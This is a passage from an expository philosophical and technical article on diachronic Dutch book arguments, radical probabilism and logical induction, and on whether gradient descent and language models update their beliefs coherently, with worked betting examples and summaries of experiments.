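If two doctors read the same report and both end up with a credence of 0.7, the betting argument counts against only the one who had planned to. This may seem odd, since the other doctor escapes criticism just by not thinking ahead. A defender of Lewis can reply that she must have been disposed to respond as she did. But her response may have depended on a conversation at lunch, or on which considerations came to mind, in which case nothing true of her that morning determined it.

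Pettigrew, in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*, agrees with van Fraassen that people need not keep to their plans. Someone may come to think that her earlier credences were biased, or that they gave too little weight to how much a hypothesis would explain, or too much to its being ad hoc. Changing one's mind isn't irrational, so departing from conditionalization as a result can't be irrational either. Pettigrew therefore applies the norm only to the plan a person has before the evidence comes in.

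Maher sets a limit to this freedom. He rejects Reflection as a requirement on present credences, but holds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to *implement* a change that violates it. Suppose the doctor has seen a positive result, has credence 0.6 in infection, and could take a pill that would lower it to 0.4. At 0.4 she would withhold the treatment from the earlier example, which she now expects to do 0.2 units of good, so taking the pill is a mistake by her present credences. A doctor who rethinks her starting point is different because she doesn't choose the new credence while still preferring the old one.

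In *Against conditionalization* (1990), Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos reject the rule itself. Kyburg had long argued that Dutch books have little to do with probability, because anyone who can follow a deductive argument can see when a set of bets must lose, and will refuse it whatever her credences are. On his rival theory, a person's probabilities should come from what she knows about frequencies. If she learns that a patient belongs to a group with a known infection rate, that rate may become her probability that the patient is infected, even if it differs from her earlier conditional credence.

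The reply to Levi and Maher also applies to Kyburg's first point. If the doctor refuses the morning tickets but will still sell too cheaply in the afternoon, her own morning credences already lead her to expect a loss. If the theory of frequencies assigns a probability to infection for every body of evidence, it also supplies an updating plan, which Lewis's bookmaker can read as easily as the doctor can. So someone who adopts the theory can't also claim van Fraassen's exemption for people without rules. Kyburg's probabilities are often intervals, however. A doctor who will buy a ticket only below 50 cents and sell it only above 70 gives a bookmaker much less opportunity to guarantee a profit than one with a single price.

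### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey had a more general reason to reject the demand for a plan. Clarence Irving Lewis (not David Lewis) had written that there is "no probability without certainty", meaning that any merely probable belief must rest on something the person is sure of. Jeffrey denied this. His rule for the cloth seen by candlelight does not require certainty, but it still requires the observer's conditional credences to stay fixed. His mature view, radical probabilism, drops that requirement too, so a person's credences may change after an experience, or just after more thought, even when she has learned no proposition that accounts for the change.

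Jeffrey still considered himself a Bayesian. He said that for Clark Glymour, a critic of Bayesianism, "you aren't a Bayesian unless you update your personal probabilities by conditioning", and he set out to defend a version of Bayesianism without that requirement.

Jeffrey thought that we know about our own changes of belief much as we would know about those of a flatmate whose opinions we heard only at breakfast. Suppose she conditionalizes perfectly on everything she sees and hears. Yesterday she was 40 per cent confident that it would rain at the weekend, and today she is 55 per cent confident. She can mention a reason or two, but neither of you can list all the evidence that changed her opinion. You could still judge whether her opinions were coherent and whether they tended to drift in a predictable direction. Jeffrey saw no need to assume that a complete list of observations, each known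 with certainty, lies behind our own changes of belief.

### What the bookmaker can still exploit

In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) asks what remains of the betting arguments if we assume nothing about how beliefs change. He begins with the example of a fruit market. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for $3, to be delivered tomorrow, then buy two apples for $2 and keep $1. Tomorrow the apples will be worth at least $2, which is more than enough to buy the orange he owes.

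The trader can do this because today's prices do not equal any weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices. If we replace the fruit with tickets on propositions, we get the convex-hull condition. The argument doesn't require the prices to obey the probability axioms, or anyone to learn a proposition.

Skyrms derives additivity from the requirement that today's prices be a mixture of tomorrow's possible prices. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and everyone will find out tomorrow which of them is true, if either is. Each ticket will then be worth $1 or nothing, and the ticket on "A or B" will be worth as much as the tickets on A and B together. Any mixture of such outcomes keeps that equality, so today's prices must have it too. The ordinary Dutch book argument therefore depends on the truth being found out at some point. Skyrms notes that someone who doubts that this will happen for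 every proposition, as an intuitionist about mathematics might, need not accept the classical axioms.

The convex-hull condition asks little of a person who might come to believe almost anything. It asks more if she has opinions about what she will believe. Suppose the doctor has no idea how her thinking will go today, but on average expects her credence in infection to be 0.3 tonight. It is 0.4 now. A bookmaker makes two trades with her this morning:

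- he buys from her, for 30 cents, a certificate that will pay tonight as many dollars as her credence in infection then;
- he sells her, for 40 cents, a $1 ticket on infection.

Tonight her credence is c. She owes c dollars on the certificate, and the bookmaker buys the ticket back from her for c dollars. Those amounts cancel, so she has lost 10 cents whatever she has come to believe. The bookmaker didn't have to predict c. He only needed her earlier price for the certificate, which was her expected value of c. So the martingale condition binds her even if she has no plan, as long as she has an opinion about her future credences and those credences set her prices tonight.

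Some philosophers distrust assigning probabilities to one's own probabilities. Skyrms thinks these may be less troublesome than ordinary probabilities. A ticket on whether the doctor's credence will be 0.7 tonight can be settled tonight, but we may never find out whether a scientific theory is true.

If she will go on thinking forever, she must also expect her opinion to settle down. *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) applies the theorems about martingales that establish this. To see why, suppose a trader buys a $1 ticket on infection from her whenever her credence is below 0.4 and sells it back once her credence is above 0.6. She considers every trade fair, so she expects him to make nothing on average. But he makes at least 20 cents each time he buys a ticket and sells it back, and can never lose more than 40 cents on a ticket he still holds. She must therefore expect him to sell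 back no more than two tickets on average. If she gave any positive probability to her credence swinging between these levels endlessly, that average would be infinite. The same argument works for any other pair of numbers, so she must be certain that her credence will converge.

Skyrms points out that the standard version of this result relies on the strong idealization that a person can make infinitely many bets at once and has countably additive credences. Another version applies to people who make only finitely many bets at a time.

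### A machine with a fixed rule

Someone building a reasoning machine may doubt that any of this freedom applies to it. Even if a camera is unreliable, the machine eventually receives definite data from it, and the designer can have the machine conditionalize on those data instead of on what the camera was pointing at. The machine also processes its data by running a program, which is a rule, so its updates are predictable. By Lewis's theorem, that rule must be conditionalization if the machine is to avoid a Dutch book.

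A radical probabilist can dispute the claim that the data are certain, because the machine's circuits sometimes fail. A flexible design might attach a degree of confidence to each intermediate result and repeat a calculation when more confidence was worth the extra computation. But the designer can treat those checks as further data, or leave them to reliable hardware that the reasoning program never has to take into account. Choosing a boundary where data enter the system as certain looks like good engineering.

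The claim about predictability is weaker, because a fixed rule need not have a predictable result. Suppose the machine has to judge whether a very large number is prime. A quick test makes it 90 per cent confident, and a longer calculation will raise or lower that figure without any new data from outside. The program determines which will happen, but running the calculation may be the only way to find out. Until then, the machine's "plan" is to believe whatever the calculation supports. A bookmaker learns no more from that plan than he could have learned from van Fraassen's agent, so he doesn't know which side of the bet to take.

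This reply holds only if the bookmaker cannot run the same program first. A bookmaker with a faster computer could do so, and would then know exactly how the machine's beliefs were about to change. His profits would not show that the machine was irrational, just as the profits of a bookmaker who had already seen the laboratory report do not show that the doctor was irrational. If thinking takes time, a betting argument has to limit how much the bookmakers can calculate as well as what they have observed.

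### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a standard for reasoning about mathematics. The probability axioms are of little help there because they require certainty about every logical truth. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is either logically true or logically false. If it is true, every other statement implies it, so anyone who fully obeyed the axioms would have to be as certain of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. The ordinary Dutch book test is just as demanding, because anyone who has worked out the digit can take money from someone who hasn't. Only a reasoner who already knew all of logic could pass.

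Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. Each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process lists theorems one at a time, and the reasoner tries to assign high prices to them before their proofs appear.

The bookmakers are traders, programs that choose each day what to buy and sell at the going prices. A trader's worth on a given day is its cash plus the value of its shares, calculated separately for each assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A trader is polynomial-time if a computer can produce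 its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Each half of this definition replaces part of the old idea of a sure loss. Among all the simple programs, one will happen to contain the instruction "buy the share in 7 for the 87,653rd digit", and another the instruction to sell it. One of them will make money, and no reasoner could prevent this without knowing the digit. So a limited profit doesn't count against the reasoner. A trader has to find a lasting weakness, such as too low a price for a whole class of sentences, and keep profiting from it.

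The floor is needed because a gambler with unlimited credit can look successful without any insight. He can bet a dollar on a fair coin and double his stake after every loss until he wins, which leaves him a dollar ahead. He can repeat this forever, but there is no limit to how much debt he may run up along the way.

Suppose a reasoner's price for some sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents forever. A trader that followed the rule used above and held at most one share at a time would never be more than 40 cents down, and after a thousand swings it would be at least $200 ahead. It wouldn't have to predict when the price would turn or know whether the sentence was true. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion can't allow a trader to profit this way, so its price for every sentence must converge.

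This guarantee differs from the one for Skyrms's agents, who are only *certain* that they will converge. Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis credence 1/2, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, conditionalization returns her credence to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. If the tossing never stops, the numbers will almost surely be equal infinitely often, so her credence never settles and the simple trader's profit grows without limit. She is still safe from a sure loss because she gave no credence to the coin being fair, and the trader isn't guaranteed a profit in every case.

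Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computable algorithm can meet their criterion. Roughly, it simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and looks each day for prices at which their combined orders could make almost no profit, whichever sentences turned out to be true. The algorithm takes far too long to run for a polynomial-time trader to predict its prices by copying it. If the late digits of π have no pattern that such traders can find, the algorithm's credence that a particular late digit is 7 approaches 10 per cent. The designer's fixed rule therefore exists, but it doesn't work by conditionalizing on a list of observations. It is also impractical because, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, it wastes computing resources and its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

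### Superconditioning

A defender of conditionalization might still claim that all these changes are conditionalization in disguise. The agent has conditioned on something, and we have only left it out of our list of possibilities. Superconditioning makes the idea precise. A change from credences P to credences Q counts as superconditioning if we can find a larger set of possibilities, a probability function P* on it, and a proposition E in it with P*(E) above 0, such that

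- P* agrees with P on every proposition the agent had an opinion about;
- Q(H) = P*(H|E) for each of those propositions H.

The trouble is that we can almost always describe a change in credence as conditioning on some proposition. Suppose the doctor reads her horoscope and, for no good reason, raises her credence that the patient is infected from 0.4 to 0.8. We can invent a proposition E and stipulate that it had probability 0.6 if the patient is infected and 0.1 if he isn't. Conditioning on E would then raise her credence from 0.4 to exactly 0.8.

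| | E | Not E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Not infected | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The totals are the doctor's old credences, and conditional on E the probability of infection is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. We find the probability of E given each possibility by dividing her new credence in that possibility by her old one, then scaling the results so that none is above 1. With finitely many possibilities, this works for every change that doesn't raise a credence from 0. With infinitely many, Diaconis and Zabell showed that it works as long as the ratios of new to old credences have an upper limit. So we say almost nothing about a single change by calling it "Bayesian" in this sense. We worked out the probabilities of E from the change, as we did with the invented probabilities for the look of the cloth, and we would be doing the same if we redescribed a day's trading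 in the logical inductor's market as conditioning on some E.

The claim is stronger if it covers all the changes a person might make. Pettigrew's norm for plans allows the extra propositions but requires a single P* for the whole plan, so the convex-hull condition still applies, and the person's current credences must be a weighted average of the credences she might move to. A doctor with credence 0.4 violates this condition if she would move to 0.8 after a favourable horoscope and to 0.6 after an unfavourable one, because both are above 0.4. She would satisfy it if the two credences were 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.4 lies between them.

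To represent the second plan as conditionalization, we must treat a favourable horoscope as six times as probable if the patient is infected as if he isn't. If the doctor has never had an opinion about horoscopes, nothing in her credences conflicts with this. But suppose that before opening the newspaper she gives credence 1/2 to a favourable horoscope and thinks it has nothing to do with the patient. Her credence in infection given a favourable horoscope is therefore 0.4, but she plans to adopt 0.8. Lewis's original bets cost her 20 cents on a $1 ticket.

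## Gradient descent as a rule for updating beliefs

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, a fixed rule stated without reference to propositions or conditional probabilities. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a network that classifies X-rays takes an image and assigns a probability to each possible label, such as "infected" and "not infected". During training, a program shows it X-rays with known labels and measures its error on each. The usual measure is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 1/2 and about 1.61 for 0.2.

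The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. In a gradient step, the program multiplies these rates by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the results from the parameters. If the step is small enough, the network then gives the correct label a slightly higher probability. Its probabilities for other X-rays change too, because they depend on the same parameters. Training repeats this step many times, usually with a small batch of examples each time.

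### Learning an example and learning a proposition

A gradient step uses a labelled example as evidence, but it doesn't make the network certain of the label. With finite parameters, the standard output formula gives every label a probability strictly between 0 and 1. So after a step on an X-ray labelled "infected", the network still gives some probability to "not infected" for the same X-ray. The network's only record of the example is the change in its parameters.

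For this reason, training a network on the same example again moves its weights another step in the same direction, whereas conditionalizing on E a second time changes nothing, because E already has probability 1. The network is like the observer in Garber's objection, who becomes more confident each time she looks at the same photograph.

The possible labels for a given X-ray form a partition. But a classifier assigns no probability to which X-ray will come next, so a bookmaker could bet with it only on labels. In *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) allow for a separate distribution over inputs, and in their experiments they draw inputs at random from the training set.

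The rule is fixed in that the parameters, the example and the step size determine the result of a step. The order of the examples is often random, and if nobody can bet on the order, only the looser condition for random rules applies. The label doesn't have to be true, since the same rule applies to a wrong label.

So the main mismatch with Lewis's premises is the lack of certainty. The martingale condition doesn't require certainty, so we can ask whether gradient steps satisfy it. Huttegger (2017) argues more generally that consistency between old beliefs and new information can still be the standard for learners whose inputs are much more limited than Bayesians usually assume.

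### Treating outputs as prices

To make a Dutch book against a network, we have to assume that its outputs are prices at which it will buy and sell bets. The reason to treat them at least as probabilities is that log loss is a strictly proper score. If 30 per cent of X-rays of some kind show an infection, the output with the lowest average loss for that kind is 0.3. Someone could make the assumption about prices true by connecting the network to a betting exchange that posted its outputs as prices. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) takes Dutch books seriously partly because machine learning systems might face adversaries who create situations like this.

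But a system's output isn't an offer to bet, and the system may not act in line with it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' choices may not match the probabilities they give when asked, even if the prompt specifies a decision rule. The strongest model tested came closest to following its instructions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's credence as something researchers can't read off its parameters and have to estimate from the text it generates.

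The argument may also be circular. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein hold that we should attribute beliefs to a model only if conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are met. If coherence is a condition for having beliefs, a Dutch book against a network's outputs might show that they aren't beliefs, rather than that the network has irrational beliefs.

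A mismatch between present and later outputs can matter even if nobody bets. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that decide which data to collect by estimating how their own predictions would change. Several standard formulas for this decision are equivalent if the martingale condition holds, but can select different data if it doesn't. We can therefore use the bets to measure the mismatch without settling whether it is between beliefs.

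### A predictor with one parameter

The calculation is easy for a predictor with a single parameter. Suppose the doctor's clinic has a program that gives a probability, p, that the day's first patient is infected. Its parameter θ is the natural logarithm of the odds, so

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

Let y be 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. The gradient of the log loss is p − y, so a gradient step of size 1 changes θ to θ + (y − p).

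On Monday morning p is 0.2 and θ is −1.386. If Monday's patient is infected, θ rises by 0.8, and on Tuesday p is 0.357. If the patient isn't infected, θ falls by 0.2, and on Tuesday p is 0.170. By the program's own probabilities for Monday's patient, the average is

0.2 × 0.3575 + 0.8 × 0.1699 = 0.2074.

Suppose that on Monday the program also posts 0.2 as its price for Tuesday's patient, since it has only one parameter and no way to distinguish the days. That price is 0.0074 below the average later price. A bookmaker who knows the rule can exploit the difference with three trades:

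- On Monday he buys from the program, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if Tuesday's patient is infected.
- He also sells it, for $3.75, a ticket that pays $18.76 if Monday's patient is infected.
- On Tuesday morning he sells back the ticket on Tuesday's patient at the new price.

The table shows the program's gains and losses in dollars.

| | Monday's patient infected | Monday's patient not infected |
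|---|---|---|
| Price it gets for the Tuesday ticket | +20.00 | +20.00 |
| Price it pays for the Monday ticket | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| Payout on the Monday ticket | +18.76 | 0 |
| Price it pays to buy back the Tuesday ticket | −35.75 | −16.99 |
| Net result | −0.74 | −0.74 |

The bookmaker gains 74 cents either way, or 0.74 cents per dollar of stake. He never needs information that the program lacks about whether either patient is infected.

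Reason and colleagues give a general version of these trades, in which the hedge pays out an amount equal to the later price. They also calculate how much the bookmaker can take if the agent must always be able to cover its debts. Let D be the largest gap between any event's present probability and its average later probability. The maximum sure loss is D / (1 + D) of the agent's wealth, or a little over 0.7 per cent for the clinic's program. If the agent did not have to be able to cover its debts, the bookmaker could raise the stakes indefinitely. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which searches for Dutch books in probabilities elicited from language models, tests only whether a Dutch book exists.

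### Why the probability drifts

The parameter θ itself doesn't drift, because its average change by the program's own probabilities is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. Zhumekenov and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the same is true of every parameter in a deep neural network if the labels come from the network's own predictions.

But p is a curved function of θ. When p is below 1/2, raising θ by some amount increases p by more than lowering θ by the same amount reduces it. So if θ stays the same on average, p rises on average. Above 1/2 it falls on average, and at exactly 1/2 the effects cancel. For a small step size η, the drift is approximately

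½ × η² × p² × (1 − p)² × (1 − 2p).

It therefore shrinks with the square of the step size, as the exact figures for p = 0.2 confirm.

| Step size | Probability after "infected" | Probability after "not infected" | Average | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3575 | 0.1699 | 0.2074 | 0.0074 |
| 0.5 | 0.2716 | 0.1845 | 0.2019 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1 | 0.2131 | 0.1968 | 0.2001 | 0.00008 |

A program with smaller steps usually takes more of them. But ten steps of size 0.1 produce a total drift of about 0.0008, roughly a tenth of the drift from one step of size 1.

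A different choice of parameter can remove the drift. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) describes a gradient update that divides by the Fisher information, a measure of how much information an observation provides about the parameter, and uses a step size of 1/i for the i-th example. If the parameter is p itself, the new probability is p + (y − p)/i, which equals p on average. With i = 5, the clinic's program would move from 0.2 to 0.36 if y = 1 or to 0.16 if y = 0. A Bayesian with a suitable prior over the infection rate would reach the same figures by conditionalizing.

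The resemblance holds more generally. Cui and Walker (2025), in *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions*, show that a gradient step approximates, to first order, the change in a Bayesian's average estimate of a parameter, with the step size replacing the variance of her beliefs about it. Her variance normally shrinks as she sees more data, so a program with a constant step size resembles someone who never becomes surer of the infection rate, however many patients she sees.

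Some common training methods drift much more. With momentum, for example, each step also repeats a fraction of the previous one. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the fraction is 0.9, and the previous step raised θ by 0.08. The next step then adds 0.072 to θ on top of the usual change, whatever the new label. Starting from p = 0.2, the average new probability is about 0.212, a drift about 150 times as large as without momentum.

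### Pricing only the next label

The bookmaker profited by trading on Monday in a ticket on Tuesday's patient. Suppose instead that each morning the program posts a price only for that day's patient, and all tickets pay out that evening. We can then multiply the program's successive probabilities to get a probability for each combination of results.

| | Tuesday's patient infected | Tuesday's patient not infected |
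|---|---|---|
| Monday's patient infected | 0.0715 | 0.1285 |
| Monday's patient not infected | 0.1359 | 0.6641 |

This uses the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first member, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains that we can also use the rule in reverse, to construct a proper joint distribution from a series of conditional ones. In the table, the probability that Tuesday's patient is infected, given that Monday's was, is 0.0715 / 0.2, or 0.357, which is the probability the program adopts. The program therefore conditionalizes on this joint distribution, so by the converse theorem, no bookmaker who knows only what the program has learned can guarantee it a loss.

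The same construction is used in data compression. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a network's current prediction determines the code for the next label, and the network then updates on that label before predicting another. The total message length is minus the logarithm of the joint probability of the labels.

Every fixed rule has this kind of coherence. Even a program that moved to 0.9 after a healthy patient and to 0.1 after an infected one would have it, with a joint distribution in which infected and healthy patients tend to alternate. The gradient program's distribution is also odd, because the order of the patients affects the probability, although nobody designed the program that way. An infection on Monday only has probability 0.1285, and an infection on Tuesday only has probability 0.1359. The rule that moves to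 0.36 or 0.16 gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.128.

Posting more prices makes the program more vulnerable. With its parameter held at Monday's value, the usual formula treats the patients as independent and gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that both are infected. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines both this fixed-parameter product and the product of a network's successive predictions. If the program used the fixed-parameter product to set its prices on Monday, it could conditionalize only by staying at 0.2 whatever happened, so it would never learn.

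The model does learn from Monday's patient, so Lewis's bets work against it. The bookmaker pays the model $20 for a ticket worth $100 if Tuesday's patient is infected, in a trade that stands only if Monday's patient is infected. He also sells the model an identical ticket for $20, in a trade that stands only if Monday's patient isn't infected. On Tuesday he reverses whichever trade still stands, gaining $15.75 if Monday's patient was infected and $3.01 if not. By adding a bet on Monday's patient, he can make his gain $5.56 in both cases.

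| Prices the program posts on Monday | Sure loss on $100 tickets, step size 1 | Sure loss on $100 tickets, step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's patient only | none | none |
| Tuesday's patient too, at 0.2 | 74 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Combinations too, as if independent | $5.56 | 52 cents |

With a step size of 0.1, the loss in the last row falls by a factor of about ten instead of a hundred, because this loss depends on how far the probability moves in each case, not just on the average. All three rows use the same learning rule and differ only in which bets its outputs price.

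### Forecasts several steps ahead

*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) studies how such bets depend on how far ahead a forecaster looks. Each day the forecaster announces probabilities for the next K observations. A sceptic can buy and sell tickets on those observations, with the probabilities as prices, and trade them again at the next day's prices. If K is 1, every ticket is settled before the next forecast, so the sceptic can't resell anything.

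If the forecasts cover more than the next observation, the sceptic's result has two parts. One comes from betting on the next observation. The other comes from any difference between the new forecast and the previous forecast conditional on what has just happened, and it is always zero for a forecaster who conditionalizes. Long forecasts also soon become impractical. The clinic's program would need over a billion numbers to give a probability to every sequence of results for 30 patients.

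Vovk also proves that a record of forecasts and outcomes alone can't show that the forecaster was incoherent from one day to the next, provided that every forecast gives every sequence of outcomes a positive probability. However erratic the record, we can represent each change of forecast as superconditioning on everything the forecaster had just learned. For example, a weather service may change its forecast because it has received data from other stations or carried an old calculation further.

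This defence doesn't cover the clinic's program, because only Monday's result reaches it overnight and the bookmaker knows in advance how it will respond. A large network is harder to exploit if it trains on thousands of other examples between posting one price and the next. The bookmaker would have to hedge against all of those examples at prices the network posted, or find a drift in its prices that goes in the same direction whatever the examples are.

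### Conditioning on text

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After training, it can still learn in a limited sense while its parameters stay fixed. If a user lists the symptoms and test results of 20 patients, the model may use the pattern to predict another patient's result. Researchers call this in-context learning.

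Adding text to a language model's input fits Lewis's premises much better than a gradient step does. By the chain rule, the model's token probabilities define a joint distribution over whole texts. Its probability for the next token is that distribution's conditional probability for the token given all the text so far, so adding text to the input amounts to conditionalizing on that text, whatever values the parameters have. The possible next tokens form a partition, the input shows which one occurred, and the model's response to each is definite.

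However, the model conditions on how the text continues, not on what the text claims. The words "the test was positive" might come from a novel or from a clerk as unreliable as the doctor's.

The joint distribution protects the model only against bets on tokens. If we read its outputs as prices for bets on propositions, the same proposition can have different prices in different contexts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that this can happen even if the model's predictions match the true distribution of its training text. For example, the model might price a bet on a proposition at 70 cents in a context where writers usually affirm it and at 30 cents in one where they usually deny it. A bookmaker who sells the model the bet at 70 cents and buys it back at 30 gains 40 cents whether or not the proposition is true.

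The problem with Tuesday's patient can also arise here. Suppose a user lists 20 patients and asks about the 25th, and the model answers as if asked about the 21st. That answer is coherent only if it equals the average of the answers the model would give after seeing four more results generated from its own predictions. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this, and *Position* (2025) reports that Falck and colleagues found that language models don't satisfy the condition well.

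### Regret bounds

Gradient descent does have a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the learner's regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed parameter value, usually the best one in hindsight.

For the clinic's program, let u be any fixed value of θ, and write g for the gradient p − y. A gradient step changes the squared distance between θ and u by

−2η × g × (θ − u) + η² × g².

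Log loss is a convex function of θ, meaning that its graph never goes below any of its tangent lines. It follows that the program's loss on an example is greater than the loss of u by at most g × (θ − u). We can add this up over T examples, using the facts that g² is at most 1 and that a squared distance can't be negative. The result is

regret ≤ D² / (2η) + η × T / 2,

where D is the distance between θ and u at the start. With a step size of D/√T, the bound becomes D × √T. Martin Zinkevich proved a general result of this kind for convex losses in 2003.

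Suppose the program starts at 0.2 and sees 10,000 patients, and we compare it with always predicting 1/2. Then D is 1.386, the step size is about 0.014, and the program's total loss is at most 139 higher, or 0.014 per patient. This bound holds for every possible sequence of infections, even those that are very improbable under the program's own predictions.

Coherence alone doesn't guarantee low regret. If a Bayesian is certain that each patient has an independent 0.2 chance of infection and conditionalizes perfectly, no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss. But if half of the 10,000 patients turn out to be infected, her total log loss will be 2,231 higher than if she had always predicted 1/2. A gambler who divided his money equally each day between tickets on "infected" and "not infected" at her prices would see it grow by an average of 25 per cent per patient, compounded. Against the gradient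 program, his average growth could be at most 1.4 per cent. Low regret doesn't guarantee coherence either, because the gradient program can suffer a sure loss if it prices Tuesday's patient on Monday.

Vovk proves a related bound for someone who acts on forecasts K steps ahead by choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss under those forecasts. Suppose she makes about N decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. For a small ε, either her total loss exceeds that of any rival series of decisions by less than 2√(KN × ln(1/ε)), or a sceptic who never goes into debt can multiply his money by at least 1/ε by betting against the forecasts. With 10,000 decisions and ε = 0.01, the limit on her excess loss is 429 for forecasts one step ahead and 1,136 for forecasts seven steps ahead. The forecaster doesn't have to conditionalize, but the result guarantees this limit only if the sceptic can't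 multiply his money that much.

The regret bound for gradient descent doesn't extend to deep neural networks in general. Their loss isn't a convex function of their parameters, so its graph can fall below a tangent line, which invalidates the step in the proof that compares the program with u.

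## Experiments on how trained neural networks revise their predictions

Deep networks are too complicated for the exact calculations we made for the clinic's program, so researchers have to measure how their predictions change. Some experiments compare a network's predictions with those of a separate Bayesian reasoner, and others compare them with the network's own earlier predictions. Only the second kind can reveal a diachronic Dutch book.

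### Where training ends up

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Training the same architecture many times from random starting points produces a somewhat different network each time. A Bayesian who had seen the same examples would spread her credence over many possible networks. Researchers have asked whether the probability that training produces a given network roughly matches her credence in that network.

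The early work was mainly theoretical. With a constant step size, the random batches keep the parameters moving around their best values indefinitely. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with well-chosen settings, the long-run distribution of the parameters approximates a Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), ordinary training would match a standard method of sampling from a posterior if the noise in the gradient were equally strong in every direction, the same at all parameter values, and of the right overall strength.

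*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often training ended on each possible function with that function's posterior probability given a perfect fit to the training data, using several standard networks and datasets. It estimated the frequencies only from runs that fitted every training example. The frequencies and probabilities correlated strongly, though the choice of training method also had smaller effects.

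Such a match doesn't show that each gradient step conditionalizes, partly because the match holds across the whole collection of runs, while a bookmaker trades with a single network. A network that ends up at one function drawn from the posterior is like the doctor who became certain one way or the other at random, so only the average of her responses matched her earlier conditional credence.

The comparison also ignores everything before the end of training. Suppose a program starts the day with probability 0.4 that a patient is infected, and ends at 0.6 after a positive test or 0.2 after a negative one, as the doctor should. But at noon, halfway through its calculations, it gives a probability of 0.3 whatever the test result. A bookmaker can sell it a $1 ticket on infection for 40 cents in the morning and buy the ticket back for 30 cents at noon.

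A mismatch at the end of training wouldn't show that the network was vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book either, because it might have conditionalized on the same examples from a different prior.

### Drift from one update to the next

Reason and colleagues test the martingale condition. They have a model generate possible new data from its own predictions, then update it on those data and record its new prediction. They repeat this many times from the same starting point and compare the average new prediction with the original one. If the difference is not just sampling error, a diachronic Dutch book can be made against the model, because the data were drawn from the model's own probabilities.

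Their "incoherence ratio" compares this systematic shift with how much the updates vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the square of the shift divided by the variance of the new probability. The clinic's program has a ratio of about 0.01 with a step size of 1. The ratio is about 3 in the earlier example with momentum and a step size of 0.1, because the program mostly repeats its last step whatever the new label is.

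The ratio is about 300 times as large in the momentum example, but the maximum sure loss rises only from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the program's wealth, so the ratio doesn't measure how much money the model can lose.

A model can predict well and still revise its predictions incoherently. On eight tabular datasets, exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. A version of TabPFN, a neural network that predicts new labels from a table of labelled examples, had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a standard approximation to a Bayesian posterior, which was usually less accurate.

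Reason and colleagues also tested eight approximate methods, most of them ways of making neural networks more Bayesian, on 1,000 artificial classification problems. Each model chose which batch of data to collect next. Two formulas that always give the same answer for a coherent model led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the method. Models with higher ratios tended to have more distorted formulas, but the harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its ratio.

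In a simpler test, a linear model using one formula collected worse data than random selection would have, but with the other formula it did almost as well as exact Bayesian inference.

These ratios are useful for ranking methods only within a single problem, because they also depend on the data and the size of the update. Estimating each ratio also takes a lot of computation, because it requires many separate updates.

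### Teaching a network one new fact

If a network learns that someone attended a different university, its predictions about her occupation should often change too. Researchers in "model editing" try to insert a fact like this with a little further training. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian.

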